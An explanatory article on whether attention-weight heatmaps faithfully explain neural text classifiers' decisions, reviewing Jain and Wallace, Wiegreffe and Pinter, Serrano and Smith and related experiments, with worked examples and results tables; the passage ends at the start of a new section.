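# Attention weights on words and full-sentence explanations of language model decisions

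## What attention weights are and what an explanation of a decision should do

Attention is a component of neural networks that process language. It gives every position in a text a weight, and the network combines information from the positions in proportion to those weights. A program can display the weights as a heatmap, with the strongest colour on the word with the largest weight. For about a decade, researchers and developers have shown readers such heatmaps as the reasons for a model's output. Others explain an output with whole sentences, which they take from the text or have the model write. Both kinds of explanation look like reasons, but it is difficult to find out whether they played any part in producing the output.

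Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show a typical heatmap of attention weights over a negative film review. The reviewer wonders whether to leave the theatre or fall asleep, then adds "i finally watched the movie what a waste of time". The classifier, which outputs a number near 1 for a positive review and near 0 for a negative one, outputs 0.01, and the word "waste" stands out in the heatmap. Most readers will conclude that "waste" is largely why the model labelled the review negative, which implies that the model would have been less sure without the word. The heatmap shows only the weights, so whether it supports this causal claim depends on how the model uses them.

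### From tokens to a label

A model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. An encoder then turns each vector into a new one that also carries information from neighbouring tokens. In the classifiers that Jain and Wallace mainly studied, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text once from left to right and once from right to left and joins the two results at each position. We write hᵢ for the encoder's vector at position i.

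Attention works on these vectors. A small scoring function, whose parameters the model learns together with all its others, gives each vector a score eᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

No weight can be negative, and the weights for one text sum to 1. The model multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The vector c now stands for the whole text, and a classifier turns it into the output:

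ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here θ is another vector of learned parameters. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the products, and σ squeezes the resulting number into the range between 0 and 1. Because c is a sum, the number inside the brackets splits into one term per position:

θ · c = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ)

A position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by how far its vector moves the classifier's output per unit of weight, but a heatmap shows only the attention weight.

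In an invented three-token review, "film delighted me", the tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a heatmap would put the strongest colour on "film". If the vector at "film" moves the classifier towards "positive" by 0.1 per unit of weight, the vector at "delighted" by 2.0, and the vector at "me" by 0, then "film" contributes about 0.07, "delighted" about 0.49, and "me" nothing, whatever its weight. "Delighted" contributes roughly seven times as much as "film" with little more than a third of the weight.

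Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the same behaviour for a one-layer attention model. If the last layer maps a token's vector to zero, the token's weight has no influence, however large it is. The last layer's output for a token can also be negative, in which case a brightly coloured word counts against the label that the heatmap is meant to explain. In one of the paper's examples, the attention scores rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the five other scoring methods does. Lopardo and colleagues caution that their formulas may not apply directly to deeper networks.

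Heatmaps from trained models may still often be roughly right, because training could easily put large weights on the same vectors that most affect the classifier's output. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, so experiments are needed to check it.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

A heatmap colours each word by its attention weight, but that weight multiplies hᵢ, the encoder's vector at that position, which already contains information from elsewhere in the text. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) stated this when they introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*: each vector contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate this with made-up proportions, where the vector at "movie"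 might consist of 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A large weight at that position would then be poor evidence that "movie" mattered, since the useful part could be the information from "good".

In the invented review, too, a high attention weight on "film" might be a sign that "delighted" mattered, if the encoder had copied much of the information from "delighted" into the vector at "film". A reader can't tell from the heatmap whether it had.

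An encoder that processes each token by itself avoids the problem, and Jain and Wallace include such a model for comparison, but it cannot represent the fact that "not" precedes "good". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) proposes a compromise in which the model keeps its contextual vectors but multiplies each one by a learned number that is the same for a given word in every context.

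### Where the habit came from

Bahdanau and colleagues built their model to translate English into French. For each French word it produces, the model computes a new set of weights over the English words. The paper plots each set as a row of a grid in shades of grey, and the grids look like word alignments. When the model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright squares run backwards, starting with "zone" against "Area", because the French phrase reverses the English word order. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite later work in which scores computed from the whole network aligned words better than attention did.

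Text classification research adopted heatmaps of attention weights from translation, but without a way to check them. A classifier produces one label for the whole text, so there is one set of weights and no second language to compare it with. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. They had some evidence that the weights respond to context. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the weight on "good" tends to be low in one-star reviews and rises with the rating. This finding does not show how the weights affect the output. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) also presented heatmaps of Yelp reviews as an interpretation of its model, using reviews that the model had labelled with high confidence.

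Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues (2026) followed the same practice in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*. They trained a classifier on reviews of computer games, found large weights on "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative example, and concluded that the heatmaps "confirmed the model's interpretability". The paper is a student course project and has little standing as research, but it shows that newcomers to the field still take a heatmap as proof that a model is interpretable.

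### Faithful and plausible

The bright "crashes" shows that the heatmap agrees with a person's idea of a good reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this quality, plausibility, should be kept separate from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. It can have either quality without the other.

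*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a real example of a faithful explanation that nobody would find plausible. A classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism", and was right on 94% of messages outside its training data. In the explanation for one message, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation method is an approximation, but the training data remove most of the doubt about whether the explanation was faithful, because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that would fail on messages from anywhere else, and the explanation was useful because its irrelevant words exposed that shortcut.

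Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the reverse case is a system in which one component makes the decision and a separately trained component writes a justification. The second component learns from explanations that people wrote, so its sentences tend to sound right, but nothing requires them to reflect how the first component made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst one when a decision has legal consequences, such as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

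So asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. Testing whether explanations help people doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps showed how the model reached its output.

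Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to every method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. The dispute over attention depends partly on these definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, where they hold that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

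### Attribution and ablation

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Someone who reads a heatmap of attention weights as a list of reasons is treating the weights as an attribution. Other methods are designed to compute attributions directly.

Ablation, the simplest of them, means removing or masking part of the input, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. Leave-one-out does this for each word in turn, which takes one run per word plus one for the intact text. The invented review shows how much the result can differ from the attention weights. With all three tokens, the number that enters σ is about 0.56. If we remove "film" and assume for simplicity that the other two vectors stay the same, the softmax runs over the scores 1 and 0 and gives "delighted" a weight of 0.73, so the number rises to 1.46. "Film" had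 the largest attention weight and made a small positive contribution, but deleting it makes the model more confident of the same label, because its weight passes to a token that moves the classifier more. The attention weight, the contribution and the effect of deletion measure different things. A reader who sees a heatmap may conclude that the label depended on the bright word, and ablation tests that kind of claim.

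Ablation can also mislead, because a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova note that the output may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing word was important.

Three other scores come up constantly in this literature:

- A gradient score measures how much the output would change if the token's input vector changed very slightly. It takes one extra pass backwards through the network. Some versions multiply the gradient by the vector itself, which yields a score with a sign.
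- LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, deletes random sets of words from the text, records the model's output for each damaged copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Each word's coefficient in that sum is its score.
- SHAP estimates the average change in the output when a word joins a subset of the other words, taken over all the orders in which one could add the words.

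All three measure how the input affects the output, which attention weights do not. In their one-layer model, Lopardo and colleagues show that the formulas for the gradient and for LIME both contain the product from the worked example, attention weight times the effect of the vector. That is a good reason to prefer them for this purpose, but they are not a gold standard. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves irregularly even close to the text in question, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully.

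### Explanations in whole sentences

These scores can also be assigned to whole sentences. A single highlighted word often leaves the reader to guess how the model used it, whereas a sentence at least makes a statement. In a sentence from one of the Yelp reviews in Yang and colleagues' paper, a diner who normally dislikes scallops calls the restaurant's scallops "a-m-a-z-i-n-g". A word heatmap that highlights only the word of praise loses the contrast that makes it so strong. Highlighting the whole sentence keeps the contrast but no longer shows which part of the sentence mattered.

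Full-sentence explanations take several forms. The form most like a heatmap scores every sentence in the text and shows the reader the highest-scoring ones. In a stricter form, one part of the model picks a sentence and another part makes the decision from that sentence alone. The chosen sentence is a rationale, a part of the input offered as the reason for the decision. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, also require the model to give the same output for the rationale as for the full text. A system that answers questions from documents can instead cite the source sentences its answer is supposed to be based on. Finally, a model can produce a written explanation, which gives a reason in the model's own sentences and need not repeat anything in the input.

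The size of the unit and the source of the score are separate choices. The network that Yang and colleagues built applies attention to both words and sentences. It weights the words within each sentence and sums them into a sentence vector, then weights the sentence vectors and sums those into a document vector. Both steps use the same kind of formula, so a sentence's weight can differ from its contribution to the decision, just as a word's can. A second encoder also mixes information from neighbouring sentences into each sentence vector. Ablation can likewise remove either a word or a sentence. An experiment that compares attention heatmaps over words with ablation scores for sentences therefore changes both the unit and the scoring method. If the sentences do better, the experiment cannot show whether the larger unit or the better score is responsible.

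Some systems now offer both kinds of explanation. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, adapted a language model to read hospital notes and grade how fit a patient is for surgery. They averaged the attention weights in its last layer into a heatmap of phrase pairs. They also ranked phrases by how much attention they received from the final output token, treating this as each phrase's contribution to the grade. In addition, they had the model write out its reasons. Two anesthesiologists judged 40 of these written explanations for factual accuracy and agreement with the principles of the grading system. These checks are useful in a hospital, but they assess whether the explanations are plausible and correct, not whether the reasons produced the grade. Chen and colleagues added the request for reasons to the prompt, and they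 left it out when they measured how well the model assigns grades.

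## Two different heatmaps for one movie review, and the reply

Jain and Wallace made a second heatmap for the negative film review that contains "what a waste of time". In this one, "was" stands out instead of "waste". They changed only the attention weights, keeping the encoder's vectors and the classifier the same, and the output stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would conclude that the model labelled the review negative because of "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so it is misleading to explain the output by highlighting the words with large weights.

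Because one review could be a fluke, they trained classifiers on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries, and other models to answer questions about a text or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain outputs, the weights should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different output. Neither prediction held consistently for models with a recurrent encoder such as the bidirectional LSTM, which carries information from one word to the next.

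### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's τ (tau). It goes through every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the invented review "film delighted me", the attention weights rank the words in the order film, delighted, me, while the words' contributions to the output rank them delighted, film, me. The rankings agree on two of the three word pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

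For every test text, Jain and Wallace computed τ between attention weights and gradient scores, and between attention weights and leave-one-out scores. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so each gradient score measures how the output responds to a small change in a word if its attention weight stays the same. For leave-one-out, they used the size of the change in the output, regardless of direction. The table gives the mean correlations, with ranges where the means for the two classes differ.

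| Texts | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News, business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
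| Discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Discharge summaries, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN news, question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Nearly all of these correlations are statistically significant on IMDB, but mostly because the reviews are long. A correlation of 0.37 over 179 words, the average review length, is weak even though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

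The last column comes from a model that takes an attention-weighted average of separately encoded word vectors. Its much higher figures suggest that recurrent encoders lower the correlations by mixing information from many words into each vector. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because with the weights held fixed, the simple model's gradient score is the attention weight multiplied by the effect of the word's vector. But a similar gap appears with leave-one-out, where the model recomputes its weights after each deletion and the simple encoder's correlations are about 0.375 higher on average.

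Noise is a more serious worry. Most words in a long text have almost no effect on the output, so their order is close to arbitrary under any measure, and τ counts pairs of these words as heavily as any other pair. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but answer that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and those two scores agree considerably better with each other than either does with attention. (The sentence-pair data are an exception for leave-one-out.) They leave open whether attention picks out the same few top words as the other scores and differs only further down the ranking.

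High agreement between attention and leave-one-out would not have shown that attention explains the decision either. In the invented review, deleting "film" changes the input to σ by 0.90, deleting "delighted" changes it by 0.47, and deleting "me" changes it by 0.05. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the words in the same order as attention, and τ is 1. But deleting "film" makes the model more confident in the label, so "film" was hardly the reason for that label.

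### Shuffled weights and the search for the most different ones

In the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace kept each text's vectors the same, randomly reassigned its attention weights to different positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. For the "waste" review, the median was 0.006. Many other texts also had one word with a large weight, and the output barely changed when shuffling moved that weight to another position.

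The vectors may be too alike for the weights to matter. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Tutek and Šnajder in which all the tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction. Such a model can give its largest weight to almost any position without changing its prediction.

Random shuffles will usually miss the most extreme alternative, so Jain and Wallace also searched for it directly. They looked for the new weights α̃ that differ most from the original weights α while the output moves by no more than a small tolerance ε:

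maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where they compared the whole set of answer probabilities. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are:

JSD(α̃, α) = ½ Σᵢ α̃ᵢ log(α̃ᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (α̃ᵢ + αᵢ)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when they put weight on entirely different words. In a large share of the texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original was close to 0.69. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when one word held most of the original weight.

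Such weights are easy to find because the output of a classifier with two labels depends on one number, the weighted sum of the vectors' effects, and many sets of weights give the same sum. In the invented review, weights of 0, 0.28 and 0.72 give the same sum, 0.56, as the original 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The JSD between the two sets is about 0.37, and the brightest word in the second heatmap is "me", whose vector has no effect. The second heatmap looks like a rival explanation, but the source of the output has hardly changed, because "delighted" supplies nearly all of the sum in both cases.

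One of the paper's own examples has a similar weakness. The text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the problem. The original weights favour "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, the altered weights favour "garden" in the sentence about John, and the output changes by only 0.003. However, the answer is "garden" either way. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the question-answering examples the search just selects another occurrence of the correct word, which is unsurprising.

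The clearest exception in the experiments is the diabetes task. When the model labelled a discharge summary as positive for diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. The search could find such weights when the label was negative. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes and that the output drops when the model gives them too little weight. A negative label depends on the absence of those words, so the model doesn't need to focus on any particular part of the text.

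This exception does not show up in the rank correlations. The mean correlation with gradients is 0.38 for positive diabetes cases, lower than the 0.47 for negative cases. The length of the documents could be the reason. A discharge summary in this collection has 1,858 tokens on average, which gives about 1.7 million pairs of tokens. If five words decide the label, only about half a percent of those pairs include any of the five. τ can therefore be low even when the highest attention weights fall on exactly the words that matter.

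### What Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to

The reply began as a blog post, and Jain answered with another. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the exchange. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who published their paper later in 2019, call the concern about misuse of heatmaps genuine but object to the altered weights.

They argue that a trained model's attention weights are constrained by the rest of the model. The component that computes them learned its parameters together with the encoder and the classifier, so each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace's search bypassed that component and picked new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that any single model, with one set of parameters, would produce the altered heatmaps across a collection of texts. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their altered weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

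Wiegreffe and Pinter also deny that a heatmap explains nothing just because another heatmap gives the same output. In their words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 words and the result is a single number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same output, but the model still computed one of them. They add that the original experiments had no baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, which is needed to judge how extreme the altered weights are.

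They proposed four tests of their own and ran them on six of the classification tasks, with the same kind of LSTM.

### Uniform weights and different random seeds

In their simplest test, they retrained the model with the attention weight fixed to the same value at every position and compared its F1 score with that of the model that learned its weights. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On AG News, F1 was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the hockey and baseball messages it was 0.934 against 0.942, and on SST 0.822 against 0.831. The gap was somewhat larger on IMDb, at 0.879 against 0.902, and largest on the medical tasks, at 0.899 against 0.938 for anemia and 0.706 against 0.775 for diabetes.

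Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the two news tasks from the remaining tests. If a model does as well with uniform weights, finding that shuffling its weights has little effect is not evidence about tasks where attention matters. That is a fair criticism of the original choice of tasks, but anyone reading heatmaps from a news classifier still has a problem, because those heatmaps show weights that the task did not require. A developer can check for this by training the model once more with uniform weights and comparing the results.

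To supply the missing baseline, they trained eight more models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. On SST, the attention weights were much the same each time. On the diabetes dataset, the weights varied widely for negative cases, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those cases look less remarkable.

However, in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) noted that high variation between seeds can itself count against attention as a faithful explanation, since the heatmaps then show different reasons for nearly the same outputs. This doesn't necessarily follow, because models trained from different seeds are different models and may decide on different grounds, so each heatmap could be accurate for its own model. Comparing seeds shows how much variation is normal, but finding out whether any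 of the heatmaps is faithful would require looking inside each model.

### A trained adversary and a simple model that borrows its weights

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's outputs with different attention weights. For each text it minimises

|ŷ_adversary − ŷ_original| − λ · KL(α_adversary ‖ α_original)

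KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is used to compute JSD, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's. The adversary uses one set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights cannot be chosen separately for each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded, within limits, in training an adversary that gave similar outputs with different attention weights. On IMDb, its attention had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original's, but its outputs differed by 0.014 on average, and its F1 of 0.906 was as good as the original's. In a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method had moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration, but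 they grant that most of their curves plotting output change against attention change support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

The full results in their appendix make that concession look larger. With λ at zero, the IMDb imitation's outputs differed from the original's by 0.011, and its weights by a JSD of 0.043. Raising λ to 0.001 increased the JSD to 0.615, not far from the maximum, but increased the output difference only to 0.022, and F1 was 0.905. So one consistent model can classify these reviews equally well with very different heatmaps. The Diabetes results again differ, with F1 falling from 0.779 with λ at zero to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

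The remaining test checks whether the original weights carry information that the adversary's lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word without any knowledge of its neighbours and then averages the results using weights from elsewhere. They trained and tested it with uniform weights, with weights it learned for itself, with the LSTM's weights, and with the weights of an adversary trained at λ = 0.001. Its F1 scores were:

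| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary, because it highlights words that are informative about the label even to a model that has no access to context. On SST and IMDb, the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones, so the adversary had moved weight away from useful words.

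Anemia is an exception, because the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a surplus of positive examples with a handful of telltale words, and to an adversary that stayed closer to the original than on the other tasks. But the adversary was still far from the original, with a JSD of about 0.58 out of a maximum of 0.69. The diabetes comparison has a different weakness. Its weights came from the adversary whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. That adversary no longer imitated the original well, so one would expect its weights to be poor guides.

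The simple model's scores show that the borrowed weights point to useful words, but they don't establish that the LSTM based its output on those words. The LSTM can get the same information in other ways through its mixed vectors. If a person underlined the telling words in each review, the underlining would probably help the simple model too, but it would reveal nothing about the LSTM.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

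Both papers treat uniqueness as a question about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does not undermine the first, and that the right test would be to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. For faithful explanations, they accept that the demand for uniqueness is well defined. If a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, they write, we cannot learn how it links inputs to outputs by analysing its attention. They therefore built a better adversary instead of dismissing the idea.

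According to the summary in Jain and Wiegreffe's talk, Jain accepted part of the reply in a blog post, agreeing that one output can have several valid causes and that the basic unit should be the attention component, not a single heatmap. But Jain asked why papers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples, and whether attention identifies which of the possible causes the model used.

The heatmap is hard to defend on the first of these questions. A reader sees the weights for one text and draws a conclusion about that text. Changing only those weights directly tests whether the output depended on them, even if no trained model would ever produce the altered weights. The original experiment is therefore still a valid test of that dependence, despite the reply. But it doesn't show that an equally good model would have highlighted "was", and the trained adversary is the better experiment for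 that question.

Neither heatmap shows that "waste" was unimportant. Jain and Wallace moved the attention weight away from "waste" but left the word in the review, and the recurrent encoder had already passed information about it to other positions. The vector at "was" might contain enough of the negative tone to keep the output at 0.01. In that case, the output relies on the same evidence under both heatmaps, and the second highlights the wrong word. By contrast, if a review calls a film "terrible" in one line and "awful" in another, either word might be enough, and a heatmap that highlights only one is correct but incomplete. Testing whether the output depended on "waste" requires removing the word, as the experiments in the next section do.

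### Whether agreement between methods is a test at all

The correlation experiments drew less criticism. Pinter had objected in a blog post that rank correlation was not always appropriate and that baselines were missing, but in their paper he and Wiegreffe call the experiments convincing and do not challenge them. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) did challenge this use of correlation. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, they argue that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other scores, because those scores often fail to correlate with one another.

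They compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, two approximations of SHAP, and two methods related to gradients (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT). They used a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer (a network that applies attention in many successive layers). For DistilBERT, they combined the weights from all layers into one score per token. On IMDb reviews, LIME's correlation with DeepLIFT was only 0.07, while attention's was 0.25. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, had a correlation of just 0.11. If low agreement disqualified attention here, it would also disqualify LIME.

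For one sentence from a film review, most of the heatmaps looked similar and highlighted "technically", yet the average rank correlation (τ) between the methods was 0.01. The methods roughly agreed on the important word but ordered the rest differently. This is the noise problem that Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. Neely and colleagues also make a deeper objection, that a test of agreement assumes there is one ideal ranking. When two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, nobody can say which word should rank first.

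How far this undermines the original finding depends on the model and the task. For the LSTM on IMDb, the setting closest to the one Jain and Wallace used, the five attribution methods had correlations of 0.56 to 0.94 with each other but only 0.20 to 0.25 with attention. Some of the methods share code or mathematics, which inflates the upper figures, but LIME and Integrated Gradients work quite differently and still had a correlation of 0.65. Attention's lower agreement does not carry over to sentence pairs, even with an LSTM. On the SNLI collection, attention correlated more strongly with DeepLIFT (0.32) than LIME did (0.17).

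Agreement between two methods is weak evidence, since they can share an error. The low correlations for film reviews mean that a heatmap and the attribution scores can't both rank the words correctly. That is a reason to distrust the heatmap, but it doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly along with other diagnostic tests. The human check by itself would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing with faithfulness.

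In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested, without using word scores, whether attention gives larger weights to the encoder vectors that carry more information about the model's output. They grouped the vectors by the rank of their weight within each text. For each group, they estimated the mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the additive attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the order of the weights closely matched the order of information. The average correlation was 0.92 on a version of τ that counts errors near the top more heavily.

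They then trained adversaries with the loss that Wiegreffe and Pinter had devised, and the correlation fell by no more than 0.09 on any task. On AG News the adversary's weights had a JSD of 0.664 from the original's, so the two heatmaps had almost nothing in common, yet both still gave more weight to informative vectors. The encoder had probably copied the same information to many positions. If so, the result supports both camps, because attention does track what is informative inside the model, but the brightly coloured word may have little to do with that information. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected the vectors back to the input words. Their measure also pools whole collections of texts, so it cannot show that the heatmap for any single decision is reliable.

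### What both sides accept

By the time of their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed on most points. Both had wanted faithful explanations of single decisions, and both had searched for alternative weights and found them, though with different degrees of success. They agreed that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the data and the model. The diabetes task suggests that these conditions include a few decisive words and a model that does noticeably worse without learned attention. They also agreed that researchers have to justify whatever test they choose, because there is no record of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

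Researchers followed the trained adversary with a more worrying method, training models to keep attention away from the words the models relied on. Jain and Wiegreffe later worked together on a different approach, in which they used attention only to select part of a text, and a classifier then made its decision from that part.

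## Removing the words and sentences a model attends to most

Jain and Wallace moved attention from "waste" to "was" and found that the output stayed the same. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested trained classifiers more directly by removing the highlighted item. They set its attention weight to zero, scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Without the rescaling, the vector for the whole text would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

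The encoder has already run, so the procedure removes a vector rather than the word or sentence itself, and the other vectors stay the same. The arithmetic is the same as when we deleted "film" from the invented review, but there we had to assume that the other vectors didn't change.

The test sets a lower bar than explaining the whole model, because it ignores whatever the encoder did to the text and checks only whether the attention weights correctly rank the vectors they multiply. Weights could pass and still be a poor guide to the words, because each vector also contains information from elsewhere in the text. If weights fail, there is little reason to trust them to rank the words, which are a step further from the weights than the vectors are. In her dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) adds that nobody knows how an encoder has spread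 information over its vectors, so there is no known correct ranking to check against. She and Smith therefore had to compare attention with other ways of choosing what to remove.

### A network that attends to sentences

Half of their models were versions of Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network, which applies attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentence vectors. Between the two steps, a second encoder processes the sequence of sentences in both directions. A final classifier gives a probability for each label.

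The other half were flat networks, with a single round of attention over all the words in the document. Serrano and Smith built both designs with a recurrent encoder that reads the full sequence, with an encoder that gives each position information from only its close neighbours, and with no encoder. They trained all six combinations on four collections of text, which made 24 models. In every model they altered only the last attention layer, so each item they removed from a hierarchical network was a whole sentence.

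### Removing one sentence

For each document, they removed the sentence with the largest weight, then restored it and removed a different sentence chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of documents in which each removal changed the label chosen by hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders. The labels are ten topics for Yahoo Answers, ratings from 1 to 10 for IMDB, and one to five stars for Amazon and Yelp.

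| Documents | Average number of sentences | Only the most attended sentence changed the label | Only the random sentence did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals changed the label, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence, by a ratio of almost nine to one on IMDB and almost three to one on Amazon. Serrano and Smith also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each removal shifted the label probabilities. Removing the most attended item nearly always shifted them more, and in most of the exceptions the two items had almost the same weight. So the item with more attention is usually the more influential of the two, which counts in favour of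 attention.

But the two removals often had almost the same effect, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's. In 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the label. Including documents where only removing the random sentence changed it, the label stayed the same without the most attended sentence in 86 to 91 percent of documents. On IMDB, a move from a rating of 8 to 9 counts as a changed label, so there was plenty of opportunity for labels to change.

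### How far redundant evidence excuses attention

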